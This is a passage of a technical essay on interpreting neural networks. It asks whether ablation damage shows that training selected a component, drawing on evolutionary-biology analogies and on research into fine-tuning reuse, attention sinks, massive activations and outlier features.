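Saphra asks us to suppose that the heads form early in training and that the model gradually develops a more complex representation that doesn't rely on them. But by then the heads have become entangled with the rest of the network. She compares them to the human tailbone, but adds that they now belong to subnetworks that "generate and cancel noise", so removing them could do serious harm. This is like the earlier cancelling pair, except that one member once had a use. The ablation would correctly show that the network relies on the heads, but a researcher would be wrong to infer that they still help with grammar.

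Conversely, a structure may have mattered during training even if ablating it from the finished model causes no damage. The model might have needed the structure to learn its final solution but no longer need it. Saphra compares this to webbing that evolves for gliding before an organism can develop wings.

The vestigial heads are a thought experiment, and the real heads turned out not to be vestigial. Evidence from finished models was mixed. Pruning the heads did harm, but across 25 separately trained models, Saphra found no significant correlation between how closely attention followed grammar and how well the model handled grammar. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, which Saphra co-wrote, settled the question by suppressing this attention pattern during training, which prevented complex grammatical abilities from developing. The pruning result had therefore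 suggested the right answer, but Chen and colleagues considered it weak evidence because ablation can make a component look essential even when the network could do without it if the component were less entangled with the rest of it.

Saphra still held this view in 2025, when Quanta Magazine asked her in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* why editing a trained model isn't enough. She replied that a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French may just have "other strong interactions with the rest of the model". In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, with Saphra as senior author, criticize most work on the mechanisms inside networks for neglecting the ultimate cause of the structures it finds. This seems a fair description of the field, since most interpretability research still treats a trained model as static, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*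 (2026).

### Whether damage is still evidence of selection

The two-weight network proves only that other histories are possible, which is a fairly weak result. The same reasoning would imply that rocks are no evidence about the past, because the world might have come into existence yesterday with its fossils already in place. Geologists rightly ignore that possibility because it is wildly improbable. The best objection to the argument is therefore that ablation damage might still make selection much more likely, even though it can't prove selection.

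How much more likely depends on how often components with other histories also cause damage. Write $D$ for the finding that ablation does substantial damage, $S$ for a selected component and $C$ for a co-opted one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(C \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid C)}.$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ablation does damage in 90% of selected cases and 80% of co-opted ones. The last fraction is then 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. If we started with even odds, the probability of selection rises to

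$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.53.$$

An increase from 50% to 53% is evidence, but hardly enough to settle anything.

Nobody has measured these rates. If ablating co-opted components caused damage only 30% of the time, the same finding would raise the probability that training selected the component to 75%. But there is good reason to expect the two rates to be close, because selected and co-opted components are both in use now, by definition, and ablation tests present use. The rates can differ only because of something else, such as how often the rest of the network compensates.

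Some of these further differences may favour co-opted components. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracked features through the training of two Pythia models and found that the models came to rely disproportionately on some early features. Later features became organised around the early ones, in a hierarchy that included 64% of the smaller model's active features by the end of training. If a component becomes important because it formed first, large ablation damage may reflect its age more than what training selected it to do.

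Repeating the ablation doesn't help much either, because the results aren't independent. Once we know that the network relies on the component, we expect further ablations to do damage whichever history is correct. If ten ablations did each provide independent evidence with a ratio of 1.125, together they would raise the probability from 50% to 76%.

Ablation damage separates components in use from idle ones far better than it separates adaptive components from co-opted ones. To illustrate, we can add a third category of idle components, whose ablation causes damage only 5% of the time, and give all three categories the same prior probability.

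| Component | Probability before | Chance of damage | Probability after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 33.3% | 90% | 51.4% |
| Co-opted | 33.3% | 80% | 45.7% |
| Idle | 33.3% | 5% | 2.9% |

The probability that training selected the component rises from 33% to 51%, but the probability of co-option rises almost as much. Nearly all of the change comes from ruling out the possibility that the component is idle, so the finding barely helps us choose between selection and co-option.

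Biologists disagree about how far a similar inference works for genes. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology*, regard experiments on causal roles as an invaluable way to find candidates for selected functions, but say that nobody knows what fraction of the candidates are genuine. *Non-coding RNA*, a review of RNA molecules that don't code for proteins, argues more optimistically that such experiments can distinguish functional RNA from junk if the experimenter chooses an appropriate role. The choice of role matters for networks too. Damage on text like the training data is more relevant to selection than damage on a task invented afterwards, because only the former resembles what the loss measured. But a co-opted component can also lower the training loss, so even the best choice of role mostly helps to exclude components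 that do nothing.

A yeast experiment shows that the effects of deleting a gene can be only loosely related to its selected function. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling gene functions from knockout effects by evolutionary analyses*, deleted HAP4, a gene that regulates energy production in the cell. The activity of 195 other genes changed; 65 of these changes were in related processes that matched HAP4's known function, and the other 130 were scattered across unrelated ones. In a closely related species, the same deletion reproduced 27.7% of the first group but only 5.4% of the second, which suggests that evolution had shaped few of the scattered effects. Yet the changes in both groups were about equally large, so a researcher could not have told the groups apart by effect size alone.

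HAP4 has a selected function, so this experiment is about which of a part's effects it was selected for. The same issue arises when ablating one head hurts a model on ten tasks. Even if we knew that training had selected the head for one of them, we might not be able to tell which from the size of the damage.

### Assumptions that would strengthen the inference

Damage is better evidence of selection when we can add an assumption that makes the alternatives unlikely. In the two-weight network, two assumptions are enough. If $w$ started at 0, something must have raised it, which rules out the first history. If the loss never acted on $w$ through any other output, the third is ruled out too. That leaves the second history, in which the loss built the unit's input weight for its present role.

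Both assumptions are harder to justify in a real model. A developer can save the starting weights, but observing that they look like noise isn't enough, because Zhong and Andreas showed that random weights can already do a surprising amount when given suitable inputs. A head in a language model also affects predictions on every kind of text, so it would be very difficult to show that the loss never shaped it through some other role.

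Weight decay supports the narrower assumption that unused structures fade away. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained small transformers to recognise balanced sequences of brackets. Some one-layer models judged unusual sequences by their first symbol alone, and all of these had been trained without weight decay. The paper hypothesises that this crude rule survived from early training as a vestigial circuit, which the models had learned to suppress on ordinary inputs. If so, weight decay makes such leftovers less common and a component's survival better evidence that the network uses it. Weight decay does much less to rule out co-option, because the loss can maintain a co-opted component once the network uses it. Whether this maintenance counts as selection is a separate question.

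Biologists also look for signs of what they call special design. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, summarise the signs George Williams proposed: a trait may be extremely efficient, subtly complex, highly specialised or universal in its species. A researcher could look for the same signs in a network, for example by checking whether a head closely fits its task and whether similar heads appear under different random seeds. Suppose a close fit occurs in 60% of selected components and 10% of co-opted ones, and is independent of damage within each group. Finding both damage and a close fit would then raise the probability of selection from 50% to 87%.

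Almost all of that increase comes from the fit, so it depends heavily on the assumed 10%. Heads in the random transformers produced the neat attention pattern of an induction head without any training of their own weights, which is a reason for caution about that assumption. Recurrence across seeds, as with the robot networks, doesn't show that the loss is the cause either. Measuring how often a close fit arises without selection would require training networks in which the role can't lower the loss and counting how often the structure still appears.

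## Dependence that arises without selection

A part can become indispensable without having been selected for its role. Other parts change in ways that work only while it is present, so removing it later causes damage. Biologists have reconstructed this process in two protein families by recreating ancestral proteins and testing what they could do.

### Receptors that can no longer separate

Steroid hormone receptors are proteins that respond to hormones such as oestrogen and cortisol. Some work in pairs, called dimers, and splitting a pair can leave unstable proteins that clump together. This result alone does not show that natural selection favoured pairing because it helps the receptor work.

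Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues inferred the sequences of ancient receptors from those of their living descendants, then made the proteins in the lab. According to UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020), the ancient receptors worked no differently as pairs than they would have alone, yet the pairing has lasted for 450 million years.

Proteins usually fold with their oily (hydrophobic) parts inside, away from water. If a mutation puts an oily patch on the surface of a protein that works alone, the protein folds badly and natural selection removes the mutation. In a pair, the surfaces where the two proteins meet are shielded from water, so the same mutation does no harm there and can persist. After enough of these mutations, the proteins can't separate without exposing a large oily patch to water.

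One later branch of the family lost its dependence on a partner. Its receptors kept the oily patch but work singly, because an extra stretch of the same protein folds over it. The patch had to be covered for the receptors to work, but a partner was only one way to cover it.

The researchers also examined hundreds of dimers in a database of protein structures and found that most had become entrenched in this way. This doesn't mean that most pairing is useless. Hochberg pointed out that the same process also makes useful complexes harder to lose, so the harm from splitting a pair is a poor guide to whether pairing was ever beneficial.

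### The third protein in a yeast pump

*Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, 2012) examines a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. The pump includes a ring of protein subunits. Animals and most other organisms with complex cells build this ring from two kinds of subunit, Vma3 and Vma16, but fungi also need a third, Vma11. In yeast, deleting the gene for any one of the three makes the pump fail.

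Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single protein whose gene duplicated more than about 800 million years ago. Finnigan and colleagues inferred the sequences of this ancestor and its early descendants from 139 related proteins. They then put the ancient genes into yeast that lacked the modern ones and tested whether the yeast could grow in a high concentration of calcium chloride, which requires a working pump.

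| Ancient protein added | Yeast without Vma3 | Yeast without Vma11 | Yeast without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ancestor | Grows | Grows | Grows partially |
| Early Vma3 | Grows | Does not grow | Not fully |
| Early Vma11 | Does not grow | Grows | Not fully |
| Early Vma3 and Vma11 | – | – | Grows |

Each descendant could perform only one of the shared ancestor's two functions. The ancestor and an ancient Vma16 together restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern subunits.

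Finnigan and colleagues attached the ancient proteins to one side or the other of Vma16 to find out what the descendants had lost. The ancestor worked on both sides, early Vma3 on only one, and early Vma11 only on the other. Just after the duplication, the two copies were identical and either could fill any position. One copy could then lose the ability to bind one side of Vma16 without harm, because the other copy could still bind there. Once each copy had lost the ability to bind a different side, the ring needed both. A single historical mutation stopped the ancestor from replacing Vma3, and another greatly weakened its ability to replace Vma11.

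Finnigan and colleagues thought the ring had six subunits. According to more recent work reviewed in *Structural and Functional Diversity of Two ATP-Driven Plant Proton Pumps*, the yeast ring has ten: eight copies of Vma3 and one each of the others. The correction does not affect Finnigan and colleagues' argument, which depends on which subunits can sit next to each other, not on their number.

Yeast now needs Vma11, but the pump that contains this protein once worked without it. Finnigan and colleagues found no sign that adding Vma11 brought a new ability.

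### Constructive neutral evolution and its critics

Arlin Stoltzfus proposed a general account of such cases in 1999 and called it constructive neutral evolution. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. An organism begins with some excess capacity, such as a spare copy of a gene. The spare masks a mutation that would otherwise be harmful, so the mutation can spread through the population by chance. Although the extra part never made the organism fitter, the organism now needs it, and natural selection removes any further mutation that would break it.

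In 2010, Gray and colleagues called the masking "pre-suppression" and compared the process to a ratchet. It can be reversed, but *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* points out that mutations can deepen the dependence in more ways than they can undo it.

Critics of the theory often dispute the order of events. In some single-celled parasites, the cell must heavily edit the RNA copies of many mitochondrial genes before it can make working proteins from them. Stoltzfus argues that the editing machinery existed first and that the genes decayed because editing hid the damage. Cavalier-Smith argued that the damage came first, building up while a temporary lack of oxygen made it harmless, and that selection then favoured machinery to correct it. That would make the machinery an adaptation. Speijer, another critic, has also defended a selective explanation.

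Nobody can also rule out a small benefit that experiments have missed. Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, conceded this for the yeast ring but thought neutrality was the most justifiable default. That seems right for the ring, where experiments recreated the loss of function step by step, but it would be riskier for a structure that nobody has reconstructed. Other researchers reconstructed the history of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, and found that its first pairing may have been neutral, but that the step from two units to four immediately brought useful new properties. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues favour the theory but accept that most of its proposed examples are still speculative and that it has no mathematical form.

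Splits like the one between Vma3 and Vma11 may also have happened many times. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight other duplications that resemble it. If one or two common mutations are enough to cause such a split, we would expect it to recur even without any benefit, so its recurrence would not show that it was adaptive.

### How later weights come to depend on a component

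Gradient descent can create the same kind of dependence, because it fits each weight to whatever the other components are doing at the time, whether or not that is useful. The random transformers of Zhong and Andreas are an extreme case, since training fitted other weights around heads it never changed.

A small example shows how a component can become necessary while the loss pushes against it. Return to the cancelling pair and its irrelevant quantity $z$, with mean 0 and variance 4. Let the first component add $pz$. A later component, which calculates $z$ for itself, adds $bz$. The output and the average loss are

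$$\hat y = y + (p+b)\,z, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y)^2\big] = 2(p+b)^2,$$

and the two slopes are equal:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 4(p+b).$$

Suppose that $p$ starts at 1 and $b$ at 0. The first component is then purely harmful, and zeroing it would lower the loss from 2 to 0. If we freeze $p$ and train $b$, then $b$ falls to −1 and the loss reaches 0. Zeroing the first component now raises the loss from 0 to 2. The component has not changed, but the network now depends on it. Training never favoured the component, because the slope of the loss with respect to $p$ was positive until $b$ had finished adjusting. Gradient descent would have reduced $p$ if we had not frozen it.

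This differs from constructive neutral evolution in one respect. The mutations that made yeast depend on Vma11 brought no known benefit, whereas training changed $b$ because this lowered the loss. In the terms used for networks, training selected the later weight for cancelling $z$, and the earlier component became necessary as a result.

The analogy fails more seriously when both weights can change. Because their slopes are equal, gradient descent lowers $p$ and $b$ by the same amount at each step, and they settle at 0.5 and −0.5. If we add weight decay, they then shrink towards zero together while the loss stays at zero. The last row below uses the rate from the earlier example, one part in 100,000 per step.

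| State of the network | $p$ | $b$ | Loss | Damage from zeroing the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| After training $b$ only | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| After training both | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After training both for 100,000 steps with weight decay | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.07 |

Evolution can't coordinate changes like this, because a mutation that weakens one partner doesn't come with a matching mutation in the other. Each mutation has to survive by itself. The receptors could in principle have lost their oily patches one mutation at a time while still paired, but mutation tends to make hidden surfaces oilier. In the example, weight decay has the opposite effect and gradually removes the dependence.

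Dependence in a network may therefore be less permanent than in a protein, but it can easily outlast training. Weight decay is slow, and the example is an easy case because the two weights can shrink together without the loss ever rising. In a large network, dozens of later components may have adjusted to the same signal, and some may also use it for something useful. Removing the signal might then require the loss to rise first, which gradient descent tends to avoid.

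### Reuse after the objective changes

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first pretrain it to predict the next token in a large collection of text. They may then fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples, or use reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more likely. A component that existed before a new stage began can't have arisen because of that stage's objective, so a change of objective is the clearest opportunity for co-option.

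Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) provided an early case in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave Llama-7B prompts that listed objects in seven labelled boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. When they kept 72 attention heads and all the MLP layers intact and set the remaining heads to their means, the model still did this as well as the full version. They then tested the same 72 heads in Vicuna, a version of the model fine-tuned on conversations, and in Goat and FLoat, versions fine-tuned on arithmetic.

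| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored no more than 1%. The heads also kept the same roles, with some locating the right object by its position in the list, others passing that position along, and others fetching the object's name. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on the two arithmetic models, they found sets of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72, and the additional heads did the same jobs. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that model's level.

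The arithmetic models thus rely on heads that arithmetic training improved but did not create. This is not quite exaptation, because the heads kept their old role. Pretraining may well have selected them for that role, since ordinary text often requires a reader to keep track of things, but the experiment doesn't test this. Goat and FLoat improved at tracking objects in boxes as a side effect of training on arithmetic.

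Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a better example of a change of role in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, often after writing "Wait". They compared the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. They ran both models on the same 300 pieces of reasoning. For each model, they took the average activation in layer 10 shortly before a backtrack and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in the residual stream. They then added this direction to the activations of each model as it wrote.

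The direction from the pretrained model made the distilled model backtrack about as often as the distilled model's own direction did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean identical. But neither made the pretrained model backtrack. The direction therefore existed before distillation and became linked to backtracking afterwards, as the definition of co-option requires.

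Ward and colleagues don't know what the direction represents in the pretrained model, and they tested only one pair of models. The direction is also active on many tokens where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Adding a direction can show that it is able to trigger a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. The evidence here is therefore clearer about the direction's history than about the model's reliance on it, whereas the reverse is usually true after an ablation.

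Neither experiment measures how much of a trained reasoning model is reused. *Thinking Sparks!* tries to separate reused heads from new ones. It estimates how strongly the connections between components affect a model's output on contest mathematics, then keeps the heads whose connections exceed a threshold. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 56 heads passed. After distillation, about two thirds of those heads still passed, as did all the original model's MLP layers, and 32 other heads also passed. Fine-tuning on worked solutions added 34 new heads, most of which stayed. Reinforcement learning added 19 or 20, depending on the problem set, and heads kept entering and leaving the set during training.

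A "new" head here is one that already existed in the original model but newly passed the cutoff of 0.1. A head would count as new if the score of its strongest connection rose from 0.09 to 0.11. The analysis also selected the original model's heads using text in that model's style of answer, and the reasoning model's heads using text in the reasoning model's style, so some heads may have passed the cutoff because the text was different.

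The ablations give further reason for doubt. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing some of the new heads lowered accuracy on one contest from 66.2% to 59.0%. Zeroing heads that had passed only in the original model lowered it to 53.0%, so the heads that had supposedly dropped out mattered more than these new heads. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing new heads raised the score on another contest from 40.0% to 53.3%.

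The most dramatic result may even be evidence against the formation of new heads. Zeroing a handful of the heads that emerged during fine-tuning on worked solutions cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 56.0% to 0.1%. But 56.0% is the original model's score, which suggests that the ablation took place in that model. If so, the model already depended on these heads before the fine-tuning that supposedly produced them. (Zeroing may also have pushed later layers off-distribution, which would exaggerate the damage.) The evidence that further training reuses old heads is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it forms new ones.

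Reused parts can still be arranged very differently. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a model's reasoning as a series of switches between hidden states, and finds that the pattern of switching becomes more differentiated after fine-tuning in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It concludes that fine-tuning reorganises the whole process. However, imposing the fine-tuned pattern on the original models improved their performance on hard problems, which suggests that they already had many of the necessary parts but coordinated them poorly.

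## Attention sinks and massive activations as a test case

Few ablations do as much damage as setting LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations to zero. That damage can't explain why training produced them, but several groups have since tried to find out by training new models from scratch with a different architecture or optimiser. They checked whether the structure still formed and whether the models performed any worse without it.

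### How an attention sink works

Many attention heads have a narrow job, such as finding an earlier copy of the current word. On most tokens there is nothing to find, but the head's attention weights must still sum to one. If the head spread them over ordinary tokens, it would add an irrelevant mixture of their contents to the residual stream. Trained heads often instead put most of the weight on one uninformative token near the start of the text, usually the first. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

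An attention head scores each token by comparing a query, a vector computed from the current token, with a key, a vector computed from the token being scored. Suppose the first token scores 5 and ten other tokens score 0. The first token then gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+10) \approx 0.94$. If one of the ten matches the query and scores 8 instead, its weight is 0.95 and the first token's weight drops to 0.05. The first token is therefore a default sink, receiving most of the attention unless another token matches the query strongly enough.

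This default is harmless only if the sink contributes little to the head's output. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's value vector, the $W_V x_j$ in the formula for that output, is much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key is also short, but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which keeps its attention score high.

The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly every vocabulary item as the first token in seven models. In each model, more than 98% of the items developed massive activations there. (This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who described massive activations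 in 2024.)

### How massive activations mark the sink

In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP in the second layer writes huge values into two entries of the first token's vector. Most later layers add values hundreds of times smaller, so the huge ones stay in the residual stream until the MLP in layer 31 of 32 writes nearly opposite values and cancels them.

Normalisation turns these values into a mark that attention heads can detect. Suppose the two entries hold their average values, 2,557 and −1,507, and the other 4,094 entries have magnitude 1. The root mean square is about 46, so the next layer receives 55 and −32 in the two entries and about 0.02 in all the others (ignoring the learned factors). This removes almost everything that distinguished the token from other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of marked tokens varied before the second layer's MLP and were almost identical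 after it. Each head's key matrix turns this constant vector into a constant key, and the head can learn queries that match it.

Starting at layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, immediately after massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. Sun and colleagues separated these tokens' contribution to the attention output from that of all other tokens. It was nearly the same at every position and across texts, so it works like a constant that the model's designers could have supplied as a parameter.

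Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which are entries of the residual stream that are unusually large at many tokens rather than just a few. Sun and colleagues applied a published definition of outlier features and found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none in an entry that held massive activations. Attention sinks differ from both because they are a pattern in the attention weights. An explanation of one of the three may not apply to the others.

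### A need for a constant

Sun and colleagues suspected that models build this constant out of the first token because the architecture doesn't provide one. They tested this by training GPT-2 with an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ in every head. If $A'_i$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to the extra slot, the head's output becomes

$$h(x)_i = W_O\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j + A'_i\, v'\Big), \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} + A'_i = 1.$$

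The model with the extra keys and values did not develop massive activations, and it ended training with the same performance as a standard GPT-2. A third model, which had a special token at the start of every text instead, still developed them. A reserved token apparently doesn't prevent massive activations if the model still has to mark it.

Owen and colleagues got more mixed results. In their own GPT-2 runs, the extra keys and values shrank the massive activations, but the model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages. In a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, the method didn't shrink the massive activations. The largest was 1,512 with the extra keys and values and 1,416 without them, and average accuracy on several benchmarks fell from 50.3% to 49.6%.

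The attention patterns help explain the difference. In GPT-2, the extra slot attracted much of the attention that would otherwise have gone to the first token, so the sink moved instead of disappearing. In the LLaMA-style model, the slot attracted attention from layer 3 to layer 6, after which attention returned to the first token. It is still unclear why this happened when the slot was available.

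### A way to switch a head off

The vector that a sink contributes may be constant, but the attention it receives varies with the text. A head that finds no match attends to the sink and adds almost nothing, which amounts to switching itself off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads a direct way to do this. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token:

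$$h(x)_i = W_O\Big(g_i \odot \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j\Big), \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g\, x_i).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing wherever it attends.

The models have 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active on any token, and each was trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The activation figures are the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

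| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| One per output entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Restricted to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

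The models with almost no sink were better than the standard one, and extra parameters don't explain this. One gate per head adds 1.6 million parameters, whereas adding 400 million elsewhere lowered perplexity only to 5.964. The advantage also held in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130. After further training and an adjustment for 128,000-token texts, the gated version scored 58.82 on a long-text benchmark and the standard version scored 31.65.

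The missing sink doesn't account for all of this. A gate restricted to values between 0.5 and 1 can't switch a head off and left the sink almost intact, yet it produced nearly half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute things that two matrices in a row cannot. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a good language model doesn't need a sink if its heads have another way to switch off. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) note in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that Qwen3-Next, a production model, uses this kind of gate.

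Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 7 billion parameters. Adding one gate per head cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 6.4% and left perplexity at 10.1. When the model instead learned a fixed gate for each head, 41.3% of heads still had a sink. A fixed gate scales a head's output by the same amount whatever the text, so the model still uses the sink to adjust that output to the text.

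### What switching off is good for

A head could benefit from switching off for several reasons. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer moves information between tokens, and after many layers of averaging, the tokens' vectors can become too alike to be useful. A head that attends to a sink with a short value vector moves very little information, so it adds little to this mixing.

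Trained models mix less once sinks appear. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that heads spread their attention widely in early layers and narrowed it sharply where massive activations emerged. This fits the over-mixing account, but a sink would reduce mixing no matter why it formed.

In a different experiment, Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied which positions in a text counted towards the training loss. Their results suggest a benefit in predicting from nearby words.

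| Positions counted | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Sinks became rare when training no longer rewarded predictions made from short contexts. The proposed explanation is that some heads specialise in nearby text and use the sink to ignore more distant text, which matters less if the model only has to predict from long contexts. Over-mixing should be at least as much of a problem in long texts as in short ones, so under the simplest version of the over-mixing account, sinks should have remained common. However, the experiment didn't measure mixing directly, and a model trained this way may limit it by other means.

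The last column shows that the largest activations grew about tenfold while most of the sinks disappeared, so massive activations can't exist only to mark sinks.

### Gradients that pile up at the sink

Normalisation removes a vector's overall length before the next layer receives it, so it is odd that training should make one token's vector so long. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for an explanation in the backward pass, the calculation that carries gradients from the loss back to the weights. If $v_s$ is the sink's value vector and $y_t$ is the weighted sum of value vectors at token $t$, then

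$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} A_{ts}\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y_t}.$$

Attention weights scale both the values passed forward and the gradients passed back. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the sink a weight of 0.5. If their gradients were identical, the sink would receive 500 times the gradient of a single token. If the gradients pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, but the sink would still receive about 16 times a single token's gradient. In models with 0.1 billion to 9 billion parameters, Chen, Lin and Yao found that the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

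A long vector weakens this gradient because RMSNorm's backward pass divides the gradient by roughly the vector's root mean square. A token with a root mean square of 46 passes back about 1/46 as much as a token with a root mean square of 1. Chen, Lin and Yao therefore describe massive activations as regulators that protect the rest of the network from the sink's gradients.

They tested this by training models with a modification that weakens the gradients passing through the value vectors. Sinks still formed, but massive activations were much smaller. The same thing happened in a control that altered only the backward pass. With any given weights, this control makes the same predictions as a standard network, so massive activations would have been just as useful there for marking a token or supplying a constant, yet they didn't grow to their usual size.

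This finding also allows a second interpretation of two of the earlier experiments. An extra key and value draw attention away from the first token, which reduces the gradient that reaches it. The disappearance of massive activations from GPT-2 therefore fits the gradient account and the need for a constant equally well. The gate experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because multiplying a head's output by a small number also multiplies the gradient passing back through the head by that number. Kim and colleagues confirmed that active gates weaken the first token's value gradients.

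But the gradient account does not easily explain the models trained only on late positions. They had far fewer sinks, so less gradient should have accumulated and their activations should have been smaller, yet their largest activations were about ten times the usual size. Something else must have made the activations grow, at least in those models.

Even if the gradient account is right, it doesn't follow that training selected massive activations for regulating gradients. Gradient descent makes changes that lower the current network's loss, and weakening a gradient affects later training but not current predictions. The activations could still grow for another reason. RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input vector, so the gradient passed back through it is perpendicular to that vector, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer (a step of 4 at right angles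 to a vector of length 3 gives one of length 5). If training could move the first token's vector directly, large gradients would keep lengthening it until they became too weak to matter. Training moves the weights that produce the vector instead, so this is only a sketch of how regulation might arise as a by-product.

### Adam and outlier features

The optimiser is another possible reason that unusually large values line up with single entries of the residual stream, as Elhage and others suggested in 2023. If we ignore the learned normalisation factors, we could rotate the stream's axes and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing any predictions. Plain gradient descent would then train the rotated network in the same way as the original. Adam would not, because it rescales each parameter separately. Its behaviour therefore depends on the axes, and it can favour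 individual entries.

Most of the evidence concerns outlier features. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) took the root mean square of each entry over many tokens and measured how unequal these values were. Their measure is 1 when all the entries are equally large and rises as a few entries dominate. In models with 130 million parameters, it increased more than ten-thousandfold during training under every kind of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned factors.

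They then designed a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers. It keeps training stable by scaling down what each layer adds and by limiting the attention scores. At 1.2 billion parameters, it matched the standard design's perplexity of 13.9 with far weaker outlier features. Outlier features also shrank under SOAP, an optimiser that doesn't rescale each parameter separately as Adam does. A 125-million-parameter model that combined the new block with SOAP reached a perplexity of 14.71, and rounding its weights and activations to 8 bits raised this only to 14.87. The same rounding raised the perplexity of a standard model trained with Adam from 16.00 to 63.4, because a few very large values leave little precision for the rest.

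In 2025, Park and others went further and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers, so outlier features are avoidable in fairly long training runs. This doesn't settle the origin of massive activations, although both outlier features and massive activations can raise the measure that He and colleagues used. For example, one activation of 2,557 in a text of 4,096 tokens gives its entry a root mean square of about 40. If the other 4,095 entries have a root mean square of 1, the measure is about 320, even though only one token is unusual.

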